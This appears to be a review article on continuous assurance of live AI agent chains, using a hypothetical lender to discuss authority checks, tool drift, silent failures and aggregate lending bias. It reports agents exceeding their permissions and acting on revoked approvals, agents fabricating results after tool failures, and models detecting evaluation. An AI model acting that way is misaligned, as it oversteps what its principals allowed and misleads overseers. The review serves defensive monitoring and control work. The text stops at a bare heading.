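# Continuous assurance of live AI agent chains: authority, tools, policy, explanations, drift and aggregate harm

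## What an agent chain is and what continuous assurance checks

Continuous assurance of AI agents means repeatedly collecting and testing evidence that a live system of agents still meets the conditions on which an organisation approved it, and reporting the findings to someone who must act on them. The practice is new because such systems are new. Financial institutions are only beginning to use groups of agents for credit, fraud and collections work, according to *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from the research laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander.

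### Agents, tools and traces

An agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses the next step of a task. The model produces only text, so developers surround it with software that lets it use tools, such as a database search, a calculator, an e-mail account or a payments system. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and supplies the inputs. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which summarises a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held with about 140 experts in January 2025, separates tools that only read from tools that write, meaning that they change something outside the model. Somebody may still catch a wrong lookup before it does harm, but a wrong payment has already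 gone out by the time anyone notices it.

An agent delegates when it hands part of its task to another agent, along with some of its permissions. The first agent uses the second much like any other tool, and the NIST list of tool types includes other agents. Some systems also create sub-agents without a human asking for them, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies in five countries.

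An agent chain is a group of agents, with their tools and data sources, that pass work to one another to produce one decision or action. A trace is the time-ordered record of one run: the messages between agents, the tool calls and their results, any human approvals, and the final action.

### A lender's chain

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. An intake agent reads each form, the payslips and the bank statements, and organizes the information into a record. A data agent requests the applicant's file from a credit bureau, a company that tracks how people have borrowed and repaid, and adds the file to the record. A decision agent applies the lender's written policy and approves or refuses the loan. If it refuses, a letter agent writes to the applicant with the reasons.

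Twenty decision agents work in parallel, so each handles about 500 applications a month. Of the 10,000 applicants, 1,000 have thin credit files, meaning the bureau knows little about them because they are young, new to the country, or have never borrowed much. If they are spread evenly, each decision agent sees about 50 of them a month.

*A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in a loan-approval workflow. The workflow's credit-check agent computes a score between 0 and 1, with 35% of the weight on payment history and 30% on the debt-to-income ratio. The agent's written policy bars it from approving or rejecting applications, because that decision belongs to a later stage. Somebody still has to check that the agent keeps to this limit.

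Checking an agent chain requires a trace, but chains do not produce usable ones by default. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a mortgage application in which four agents each keep thorough logs, stored in separate databases with different layouts and no causal links between them. Six months later, a fair-lending examiner selects the application in a sample of 500. The bank can provide all four sets of logs, but it has no single account of how the initial credit assessment shaped the final underwriting decision.

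### Six questions

The first check on the lender's chain is whether each agent stayed within its effective authority, meaning what it may do at a given moment after every limit along the delegation path has been applied. The data agent may fetch the loan applicant's file but not her husband's, even if the bureau would supply it. Authorisation drift occurs when an agent exceeds its permitted data, tools, scope or time within a single task. In August 2026, the Australian press reported a small real case in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

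Tool validity means that a tool or data source still exists, still responds, and returns output that still means what the chain assumes. Changes in meaning are the hardest to notice. Suppose the bureau used to leave the score blank for a person with no borrowing history and now returns a zero. Every call still succeeds, but the decision agents treat people with no borrowing history as if they had the worst possible score.

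Policy adherence depends on the whole run, including the order of its steps. The lender's rules might require the chain to verify income before it refuses anyone on grounds of affordability. Both steps are permitted, but a run that refuses first and verifies income afterwards breaks the rule.

Continuous assurance also checks the letter for explanation fidelity, which is how closely the stated reason matches both what the agent did and what decided the outcome. If the letter gives high debts as the reason when the application was rejected for a short credit history, the applicant may spend a year paying down debts that didn't cause the rejection.

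Behaviour drift is a lasting change in how the chain behaves, compared with a fixed reference period. For example, the supplier might update the underlying model in March, and by May the approval rate for borderline cases might have fallen from 40% to 31%. This can happen without any single decision being wrong or anyone at the lender choosing it.

The last question is about the aggregate outcome. A local check tests one agent, action or decision, while a collective constraint is a limit that applies only to many decisions taken together, such as a maximum gap in approval rates between two groups. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives a simple example in which two agents share a budget of 10 and each tracks only its own spending. If each spends 6, both pass their local checks but together they spend 12. Neither check is faulty, because neither has access to the total.

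De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues construct the equivalent for lending. Their decision agents compute a cautious score,

$$\text{score} = \text{estimate} - \lambda \times \text{uncertainty},$$

where λ sets how heavily the lender penalises uncertainty (the full version adds some random noise). Take λ = 1, a pass mark of 600 and two applicants whom the model rates equally at 640. The one with a long credit history carries an uncertainty of 20, scores 620 and gets the loan. The one with a thin file carries an uncertainty of 60, scores 580 and does not. The local check asks whether applicants with equal scores receive equal decisions. They always do, so every agent passes on every application, while approval rates for two equally creditworthy groups drift apart. The construction proves that such cases exist. It gives no hint of how common they are, and the paper claims no more than that.

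A better local check would compare each agent's approval rates for the two groups, but at this lender it would mostly fail because each agent handles too few applicants. Suppose 30 of one agent's 50 thin-file applicants ought to get a loan in a given month and only 25 do. If the cases are independent, chance alone would typically shift that count by about 3.5, so the shortfall is weak evidence of a problem. Across all 20 agents, the same shortfall means 500 loans instead of 600, while chance would typically shift the total by about 15. This is a portfolio effect, a result that many decisions produce together but no single decision shows.

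### How assurance differs from testing, monitoring and audit

The lender will have tested its chain before release, and the tests will have missed things. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, point out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, that a model can respond differently to the same input each time, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. The lender also ran its tests against the bureau as it was last spring, so they don't cover any changes since. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how developers validate agents, accepts that checks on a running system address a gap that static testing cannot close, but it treats them as one layer among several. Most of the monitoring papers it covers specify a local safeguard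 without connecting it to the original requirements or to evidence an auditor could use.

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement of a system in operation, which would include measurements that nobody looks at. Assurance adds a stated condition to test against and a person who has to respond. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) includes the responsible owner in its definition and sets the minimum conditions for calling an agent operational in a "readiness contract". It aims to find failures early enough for someone to repair them before users rely on bad output, rather than to prove that everything an open-ended agent writes is correct.

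The definition therefore includes time. Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and the alarm. Containment means restricting what an agent may do, or stopping it, after the alarm. The lender handles around 330 applications a day. If the bureau's new zeros go unnoticed for two weeks, roughly 4,700 applications pass through the chain, about 470 of them from people with thin files.

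Continuous assurance runs some checks all the time and others only on a schedule or after a change. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, distinguishes four activities: periodic reviews, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenges in which someone independently retests the controls and the monitors themselves, and reassessment after an event such as a model update. The lender might check permissions on every call to the bureau but rerun the full fairness tests only when the model or the policy changes. *R-BED* presents its protocol as a proposal and the benefit of its way of allocating monitoring as a hypothesis.

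The boundary between assurance and audit is less settled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" for ongoing work aimed at improvement and associates "audit" with episodic inspections after the fact, though it acknowledges that other researchers use "audit" for both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the broader sense and calls for automated monitoring within an audit regime, for claims about the things that change fastest. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that audits based on documents and fixed dates cannot keep pace with agents at all. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the practical question is how much can change between two inspections. For the lender, that depends heavily on how often its model supplier and its bureau change things without telling it.

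### The state of the field according to NIST

Rao and colleagues wrote their study, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They began with 23 papers and a draft set of monitoring categories, which they prepared with some help from three language models that sorted the abstracts. Between April and May 2025, the center then held three online workshops: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside specialists, and one for 157 attendees from NIST's AI consortium. Rao and colleagues report about 200 outside experts and over 250 participants in total, but their attendance figures add up to 216. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

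The result is six categories of monitoring. They cover AI systems in general, so the match with the lender's six questions is only approximate.

| NIST category | What it asks | Nearest concern at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Behaviour drift; bureau data that changes meaning |
| Operational | Does the infrastructure give consistent service? | Whether the bureau answers |
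| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether the refusal letter gives the true reason |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Agents that exceed their authority |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to regulations and directives? | Whether the run followed policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Approval gaps for thin-file applicants |

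Authority fits the categories least well, because the security category covers attackers and misuse, and an agent can exceed its permissions without any attacker, as the gym's waiting list showed. One workshop participant did raise aggregate harm, asking how anyone would know that certain groups were not suffering a disproportionate share of adverse events, but nobody seems to have had an answer.

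The overall finding is that experts agree deployed systems need monitoring, but best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent". One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Participants said they often did not know what to measure, or what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. They also said that logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure, and that the correct answers needed to check a system's outputs arrive late or never. A lender, for example, can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

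This evidence records what practitioners said and does not measure how well any monitor works. The literature search also stopped in June 2025, before most of the work on agent chains appeared. Regulators were no further along the following spring. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, announced new guidance in April on how banks should manage their models. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and the agencies behind it promised a request for information instead.

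### Who trusts which kind of check

There is no agreed method, so specialists tend to trust the kind of evidence their own field produces. Security engineers favor checks before an action takes effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes software that recomputes what an agent may do whenever the evidence about that agent changes, though the idea has been tested only in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. Reliability engineers prefer to keep retesting the bureau connection and everything else the chain depends on. Compliance auditors want to check the whole trace against the rules, and statisticians want to compare this month's distribution of decisions with a reference month's.

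Fair-lending researchers such as de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues look at the aggregate, for the reason the thin-file case shows. So do financial-stability researchers, who worry about many firms' agents running on the same underlying model and failing together. Among them, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work within the US Federal Reserve System but speak only for themselves, go much further. They argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that when harm is irreversible, no amount of monitoring can substitute for limits set beforehand. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, so how far it applies in practice depends on how often that is true. Out of caution, the six cyber-security agencies give similar guidance, telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a description that hardly fits a chain that reads people's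 credit files and decides who gets a loan.

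## The case for checking authority at every action

Security engineers look at permission before results, so they treat an action nobody allowed as a fault, however well it turns out. The assistant that removed another customer from the gym's waiting list had no right to change the list, even if doing so delighted its user. Checking permission also has a practical advantage, because software can often refuse an unauthorized action before it takes effect. The lender can compare a proposed loan of 12,000 with a limit of 10,000 before any money moves. It can't check for a gap in approval rates that early, because the gap doesn't exist until the decisions have gone out.

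Checks on results can miss unauthorised actions. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, took three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail customers, and withdrew the agent's permission, without telling it, just before its first change to the customer's records. Four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the official scorer gave those runs full marks because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

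### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a decision agent concludes that an applicant should get 12,000. Its model writes a tool call containing the application number and the amount, and the surrounding software then processes the call.

1. The software proves which agent is calling. It holds a cryptographic key that belongs to that agent alone, and the model never handles the key.
2. It attaches a delegated credential, a signed record of whom the agent acts for, what it may do, up to what amount and until when.
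3. A policy decision point, the component that evaluates the lender's rules, compares the request with the credential and the current policy, and answers "permit" or "deny".
4. A policy enforcement point, which sits between the agents and the loan ledger, carries out that answer. It has to be the only route to the ledger, since an agent with a second route could ignore it.
5. The software writes a log entry, whether the answer was yes or no.

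Shajari separates deciding from enforcing because an approved request may wait in a queue, and the "permit" may be out of date by the time the request reaches the ledger. A decision point alone can't prevent that.

The log entry needs more than a time and an outcome. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a system that links these records to one task number: the sender's permission to create the work, the program that currently holds the task, the exact action a human approved, and a receipt from the service that made the change. An examiner could then follow one loan from request to payment without piecing together four databases. In Hong's trials, the system blocked the write when the delivery address or the assignee changed after approval. The evidence is slight because the system's developer reported the results, which came from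 only 28 synthetic runs with mock services. A comparison application built on LangGraph, a common agent framework, also blocked the changed writes, so the trials support this kind of check more than they support the product.

### Effective authority along the delegation path

The credential in step 2 rarely comes straight from a person. At the lender, a manager may approve loans of up to 25,000. She delegates approvals of up to 10,000 to an orchestrator, the agent that hands out work to the others. A developer has configured the decision agent to approve up to 15,000, perhaps for an earlier project. Effective authority is the intersection of every grant along that path with the policy in force at the time:

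$$A_{\text{eff}}(t) = G_1(t) \cap G_2(t) \cap \dots \cap G_n(t) \cap P(t)$$

Here each $G$ is one grant as it stands at time $t$, and $P$ is the current policy. For amounts, the intersection is the smallest limit, so the decision agent may approve up to 10,000 and the loan of 12,000 needs a person's approval. If the decision point had read only the agent's own configuration, it would have let the agent approve the loan. If the lender caps all automated approvals at 8,000 tomorrow, the limit becomes 8,000 and nobody has to edit the agent.

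The same rule covers actions, data, purposes and expiry dates, though these are not always as easy to compare as amounts. If a change raises an agent's limit but also requires a human signature, the agent's old and new permissions can't be ranked. Shajari therefore calls one set of permissions narrower than another only if it is no more permissive in any respect.

Hong separates conversation from delegation, so agents can exchange messages without passing on authority. For example, one agent may ask another what a payslip means without giving it any work to carry out. When an agent without permission to create work tried to delegate in the trials, the attempt created no task, but Hong ran that condition only once per system. Shajari specifies how authority should pass through delegation but doesn't test it. The intersection rule is logically sound, but these trials provide little evidence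 of how reliably software applies it down a long chain.

### Valid permissions that add up to something nobody approved

The data agent is allowed to read credit files, and the letter agent is allowed to send e-mail to outside addresses. If the data agent passes a file to the letter agent, which sends it to a mortgage broker, both agents act within their permissions, but nobody agreed to send credit files to brokers. A credential that names the purpose and the recipient would stop some of these cases, while others need rules that cover whole sequences of actions.

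A subtler form of the problem can get past a check on a single action. Santos-Grueiro calls it evidence pooling and illustrates it with a support ticket, but the same thing can happen with a loan. Suppose a supervisor approves version 7 of an application, and the applicant then changes her stated income, which creates version 8. The supervisor approves version 8, notices a problem with a payslip and withdraws that approval, but the approval of version 7 stays on file. A check then looks separately for a live approval of the application and a record tying an approval to the current version. The version 7 approval, which is still live, meets the first condition, and the record of the withdrawn approval meets the second. Both records are genuine, so the loan goes through even though no live approval covers version 8.

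The flaw is in the order of the logic. A check that takes each requirement separately establishes

$$\forall\, \text{requirement}\;\; \exists\, \text{approval that meets it},$$

when the lender needs

$$\exists\, \text{approval}\;\; \forall\, \text{requirements, that approval meets them}.$$

Santos-Grueiro proposes labelling every piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to, so that software can't combine parts of two approvals into one. A machine-checked proof shows this works, provided the services issuing the evidence are honest and never reuse an identifier.

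### Approvals that go stale

An approval can lapse after an agent reads it but before the agent acts on it. Suppose an applicant withdraws her application on Tuesday, but the data agent's credential for fetching her file is valid until Friday. A fetch on Wednesday is unauthorised even though the credential still works, because the purpose for fetching the file ended when she withdrew.

Shajari cites a similar case from OWASP, an organisation that publishes software-security guidance. A purchasing agent gets approval, someone lowers the user's spending limit, and the agent makes the purchase on the old approval. OWASP calls this "Workflow Authorization Drift". The name can confuse readers because authorisation drift properly means that an agent exceeds its limit, not that the limit changes while the agent carries on.

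Agent software doesn't reliably detect when a condition for approval stops being true before the action runs. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, approved a simulated bank transfer on condition that a minimum reserve stayed in the account. Another legitimate payment then broke that condition. The agent framework they tested still executed the transfer in all four such cases, with each of three models.

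Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for related faults, all since fixed, in the commercial agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, the product relied on an approval after the facts behind it had changed. For example, a user approved a script, and the product ran it after someone had rewritten it. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the product did, as when the displayed command left out some of its arguments. The advisories show that such faults reach users, but not how often.

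Agents often don't notice these changes themselves. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks, told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, and then altered one of those facts halfway through. When nothing signalled the alteration, the GPT model completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet in 30. An agent could discover only 14 of the 36 alterations by rereading its sources, but even among those 14, the GPT model went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9. A plain notice of the alteration cut the totals to 1 and 0. Two smaller models improved less, partly because one of them often sent the write before any notice could arrive.

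Notices take little effort to send and are evidently worthwhile, but commit-time authorisation, as Santos-Grueiro calls it, is a more dependable remedy. The service that makes the change rechecks authority in the same indivisible operation. The check requires one live approval, the facts supporting it, any earlier steps set by the policy, a match with the exact action, and a path that nobody has cancelled. It took less than a millisecond on average in operations lasting about 50 milliseconds.

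Services with this check made no unauthorised changes in the experiments, but that result was guaranteed because the service and the scorer applied the same rule. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative, because it shows that work can continue. In 12 runs by the three stronger models on a coding task, the service refused to publish to production after someone had revoked permission. In 11 of those runs, the agent instead published to a test area for which it held separate permission, as its instructions allowed.

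Checking authority at every action still leaves some gaps. If approvals live in one system and loans in another, the approval system has to issue a single-use reservation, which stays valid until it expires even if the manager changes her mind a second later. The check also misses facts the policy omits and changes that bypass the protected service.

### When the evidence behind a permission stops applying

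Permissions usually rest on evidence that the agent is fit to use them. Suppose the lender lets its decision agents approve up to 10,000 because they passed a test in February, and the supplier replaces the model in March. The test report is still genuine, but it describes the old model. Shajari bases assurance-conditioned continuous authorisation on this distinction between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies to present conditions.

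The software keeps a map of which permissions depend on which evidence. When something changes, it works out which evidence still applies, which claims about the agent that evidence supports, and how much authority the policy allows on the strength of those claims:

$$A_{\text{eff}} = F(A_{\text{declared}}, X, E^{*}, C, P), \qquad A_{\text{eff}} \preceq A_{\text{declared}}$$

Here $X$ is the current state of the system and its surroundings, $E^{*}$ is the valid and applicable evidence, $C$ is the set of claims it supports, and $P$ is the policy. The second expression caps the result at the ceiling a person has declared. New evidence can restore lost authority or extend it, but only up to that ceiling. Each change in authority raises a version number called the authority epoch. Every approved action carries the epoch that was current when the software approved it, and the enforcement point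 rejects any action whose epoch is out of date.

Shajari tested this with a simulated trading agent. A person had set a ceiling of $30,000 per order, and the policy allowed $10,000 under market conditions in which the agent had been evaluated. When the simulated market moved outside those conditions, the software cut the limit to $1,000 and removed the agent's permission to trade live, even though the agent hadn't changed. In a companion test, the gateway rejected an order approved before such a change, and nothing reached the simulated broker. The agent regained its authority when the market returned to the evaluated conditions. As intended, changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the agent's authority.

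Another test applied two policies to the same evidence. One cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the other allowed $5,000 and let trading continue. Somebody at the lender still has to decide how much risk to accept, because the evidence alone doesn't determine how much an agent may do. The software applies that decision consistently.

The tests cover only one domain. They also depend on someone declaring in advance which permissions rest on which evidence, and on information about the change reaching the software. If the lender's supplier replaces the model without telling anyone, the limit of 10,000 will still rest on the February test.

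### Whether "no" stops the work and "yes" completes it

An agent system can have an approval step that has no effect on what the agent does. Deng and colleagues tested for this by running the same task twice from the same starting point, with a human approving in one run and rejecting in the other. A working approval step must prevent every rejected action and let approved ones finish.

Across 300 pairs, the models never carried out a rejected action. In 7 pairs they left approved work unfinished, typically by asking again for an approval they already had. The software around the models caused larger failures. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, recorded approvals correctly but under some conditions never resumed the work after a pause, and it dropped 336 of 672 approved actions. Google's agent framework lost one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in a single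 reply.

Deng and colleagues also examined public templates for n8n, a tool for building automated workflows. Of the 59 they could compare fairly, 4 performed the protected action after the human clicked Reject. Three of these never checked the human's answer, and the fourth followed its rejection branch correctly but then wrote the status "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so an inspector who only confirmed that the step existed would have passed them. The rate among working businesses could be quite different, because these were only templates and were chosen for having approval paths that were easy to interpret. The lender can easily run the same test by rejecting a dummy application and checking whether any money moves.

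### How often agents overreach

Checking authority at every action would add little if agents kept to their limits unaided. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Authorization Drift Benchmark to test whether they do. Each of its 648 samples gives an agent an ordinary task, simulated tools, and bounds on data, tools, scope and time. There is an intended way to finish within those bounds and several tempting ways to exceed them, but no attacker.

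The results of a permitted call can lead an agent beyond its task. In one example, a user wants a summary of a quarterly financial report sent to the marketing team. One model reads the report and e-mails only the summary. Another follows up a mention of a coming board meeting, opens the confidential minutes and adds next quarter's budget plans to the e-mail. Both complete the task, but the second run counts as drift because the model opened the minutes.

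Each sample comes with a list of forbidden calls, and drift is scored by a fixed rule: a run drifts if at least one of its calls matches an entry by tool name and arguments. The drift rate is the share of runs that drift. A language model separately judges whether the agent completed the task, after the software removes the drifting steps so they can't count towards completion.

Cao and colleagues scored 25,207 runs by 13 models. The six models that completed more than 90% of the tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of their runs.

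| Model | Runs that completed the task | Runs with drift | Completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 61% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 17% | 53% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |

More capable models drifted more, with a correlation of 0.86 across the 13 models. The model with the lowest drift rate rarely finished a task. Ministral-3-14B, a mid-sized model, most often completed tasks properly, but a lender that chose its model on completed tasks alone would pass it over.

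Overreach was mostly avoidable. Using eight of the models and up to 32 runs per task, Cao and colleagues observed at least one successful run without overreach on 555 of 644 tasks (86.18%). Of the other 89 tasks, 54 were never completed by any model, and 35 were completed only with overreach. One clean success in up to 32 runs is a weak test, though, and on average 34% of a task's runs succeeded without overreach.

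The most common fault was collecting too much data, usually in the first half of a run. For example, the lender's data agent might fetch the husband's file long before anyone decides on the loan, which is a reason to check every call and not just the last. Splitting one model's work into planning and execution cut its drift from 61% to 8%, but the share of its drift-free runs that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

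The benchmark is a stress test built to provoke drift, so these rates don't estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary use. Its automatic filter sent a sample on to human review only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted, and nearly half the samples passed. The quality of the samples is also uncertain. One person audited 20 of them and found the intended compliant path feasible in 14, or 70%. With so few samples, the true share could be anywhere from about half to 85%. The rates could also be too low, because the rule misses any overreach that the designers didn't list.

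The benchmark omits the newest models, including the more recent GPT and Claude models in Santos-Grueiro's experiments, and has no model from OpenAI or Google. It also tests only single agents, so it can't show whether drift grows or shrinks when agents delegate. But it does establish that competent models will exceed their bounds without an attacker when doing so looks helpful, and that is enough to justify a check outside the model.

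### What permission leaves to the other checks

Such a check can refuse only what the rules exclude, and many of the benchmark's limits are unwritten professional norms. Refusing every unlisted action partly covers these norms, and Shajari's prototype did refuse an unlisted type of trade. But a mailbox search that is proper for one task may be improper for the next, so somebody has to write rules that distinguish the two.

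Permission doesn't make an action right. A decision agent can approve a loan of 9,000 for a person who can't repay it and still pass every authority check. Authority checks are useful because they leave less for the other checks to cover. If the enforcement point works, nobody has to search the month's 10,000 decisions for automated loans above the limit, and reviewers can spend their time judging whether the permitted decisions were good. That is still most of the work at this lender, because its limits apply only to approvals. Any decision agent may refuse any application, so when the chain wrongly turns down an applicant with little credit history, the agent has acted within its authority.

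## The case for retesting tools and data sources

An agent chain can start to fail even when the lender has not changed any prompt, permission or policy. Its model supplier may release an update, a search index may stop refreshing, or the credit bureau may change what one of its numbers means. Reliability engineers therefore want to keep retesting the parts of a chain that other people control. Levy and Berger's *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* traces its proposal to the legal department of a large aerospace company, where staff without engineering training had built an agent that handled sensitive work. When somebody asked how the department would find out if the agent stopped working properly, and who would be told, nobody could answer.

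### Unavailable, altered or different in meaning

A tool is unavailable when the service behind it stops responding or rejects requests, for example because a credential has expired. An interface change alters the form of a request or reply. If the bureau renames the field that holds the applicant's number, requests that use the old name usually fail with an error, which the lender can find in a log. A change of meaning produces no error, because the form of requests and replies stays the same.

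Suppose the bureau scores people from 0 to 1,000, where higher is safer, and the lender approves anyone who scores 500 or more. One night the bureau switches to a risk score on the same range, where higher means more likely to default:

$$\text{new score} = 1000 - \text{old score}.$$

An applicant who would have scored 700 now gets a score of 300, and the decision agent refuses her. Another who would have scored 350 now gets 650 and receives the loan. Every call succeeds and every agent applies the policy as written, but every decision is wrong except those for applicants at exactly 500. If 60% of applicants used to pass, about 40% pass now, which a busy manager might attribute to a weak month.

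### How often tools change

Most of the measurements cover tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard, and anybody can publish one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, checked remotely hosted servers every week for twelve weeks, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also examined the release histories of 515 servers and found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version.

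Those averages hide a lot of variation. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. Three-quarters of the entries with enough observations never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. A credit bureau with paying customers probably changes its service less often than a hobbyist does, but commercial services don't always announce changes in advance. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) cites a study of 2,224 versions of web interfaces, in which 87.3% of the services that made breaking changes had not marked the affected operations for retirement beforehand.

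Changes in behaviour behind a stable interface are harder to count, because somebody has to call the tool and compare its replies. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools over eleven weeks, while every recorded version number stayed the same. Seven tools changed their responses, mostly in fairly harmless ways. Three belonged to a weather server, whose readings should change, and three only reworded their error messages. The seventh, which recommends pages of Amazon's technical documentation, drifted steadily until its replies reached the maximum distance from the originals on day 55.

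Kim and Kang (2026) describe more serious cases in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*. They compared releases of GitHub's MCP server, which agents use to create repositories, or shared folders of code. When an agent supplies only a name, version 1.3 creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one. Two releases of a database tool called DBHub also present the same interface, but the older one changes the database even in read-only mode, while the newer one refuses. Kim and Kang selected these cases to prove the danger is real, so the cases don't show how common it is.

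A tool can also give a wrong answer without having changed. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent 15 public research services requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter. Eleven accepted at least one mistake and reported success, and some returned counts up to 691 times too large.

Whether a service fails silently seems to depend heavily on how it publishes its rules. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent altered requests to commercial services from 27 vendors. All 111 invalid requests produced an error when the permitted values appeared in a form that software could check, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only a written description gave the values. In one people search, "vp" found 28,417 people and "vice_president" found none. Li and colleagues disclose that they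 are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the vendors. Their remedy is simple. Listing the permitted values in the machine-readable definition cut one failure from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

### What agents do with a wrong result

Silent failures are frequent, and agents don't reliably catch them. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted faults into simulated tools and recorded whether six models treated the result as a problem. The models did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also treated the result as a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so the 58.8% probably overstates how often they recognized the fault. Instructing two of the models to check every result made no difference.

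In the live searches by Li and colleagues, 94 runs ended with an empty result caused by a misunderstood request. The agents tried another value in 11 of those runs but never recovered the data. In 41% of the 94 runs, they told the user that no matching records existed.

A warning doesn't solve the problem either. Dip and colleagues gave seven open models questions whose answer was a count, and made the service ignore or misread part of each request. They compared several ways of using a check that had detected the fault.

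| What the surrounding software does | Wrong answers under faults | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warns it and allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Withholds the value | 1.7% | 0–3.7% |

The agents often mentioned the warning and then reported the number anyway. Without the guard, three frontier models did only slightly better. Their wrong-answer rate was 70.2%, and withholding the value cut it to 0.5%. The guard prevents wrong answers mainly by leaving questions unanswered. With faults in a quarter of tasks, guarded agents answered 67% of them. The guard was less effective on nine real services whose documentation contained one altered filter name, where wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%.

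*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly found that agents invented a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of tool failures, depending on the prompt. They reported failures honestly when the software flagged them. One extra sentence in the prompt, naming a failure state, cut dishonest replies by a factor of about ten. Prompts evidently help an agent admit to a failure more than notice one, so the lender needs tests that run outside the model.

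### Mapping and pinning what the chain depends on

A dependency map lists everything the chain needs to work. Levy and Berger include models, prompts, tools, search indexes, files, permissions, schedules and the people or systems that use the output. At the lender, the map would connect the bureau's score to the decision agents and their decisions to the refusal letters. If the bureau announces a new score, the lender can see which tests to rerun. But a map can't show a dependency that nobody entered. The three reworded tools in the study by Chen and colleagues changed after being reinstalled at the same version numbers, because those numbers didn't fix the version of a library the tools relied on.

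Version pinning makes the chain load one exact release instead of the newest one. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* advises customers to pin the version in service before they create a new one, because its platform otherwise sends users to the latest version, tested or not. It then advises them to promote only the exact version they tested. Pinning works well for software that the lender hosts, but it can't stop the bureau from changing what runs on its own computers.

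For tools that other people run, the lender can store a fingerprint of each tool's definition, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text is edited. The lender has to store these itself, at least for MCP tools, because the public registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of 21,643 servers. Among the servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed what they advertised while keeping the same identifiers, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name.

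A fingerprint shows that a definition changed, and an interface comparison shows which fields or types differ. Even a change that leaves every old call valid may need review. In *SchemaCaps* (2026), 14.5% of 580 such changes added or widened a sensitive-looking input, like a path to local files, although most of them came from two packages. Neither fingerprints nor interface comparisons would catch the reversed credit score, because the definition stays the same.

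### Checking the values themselves

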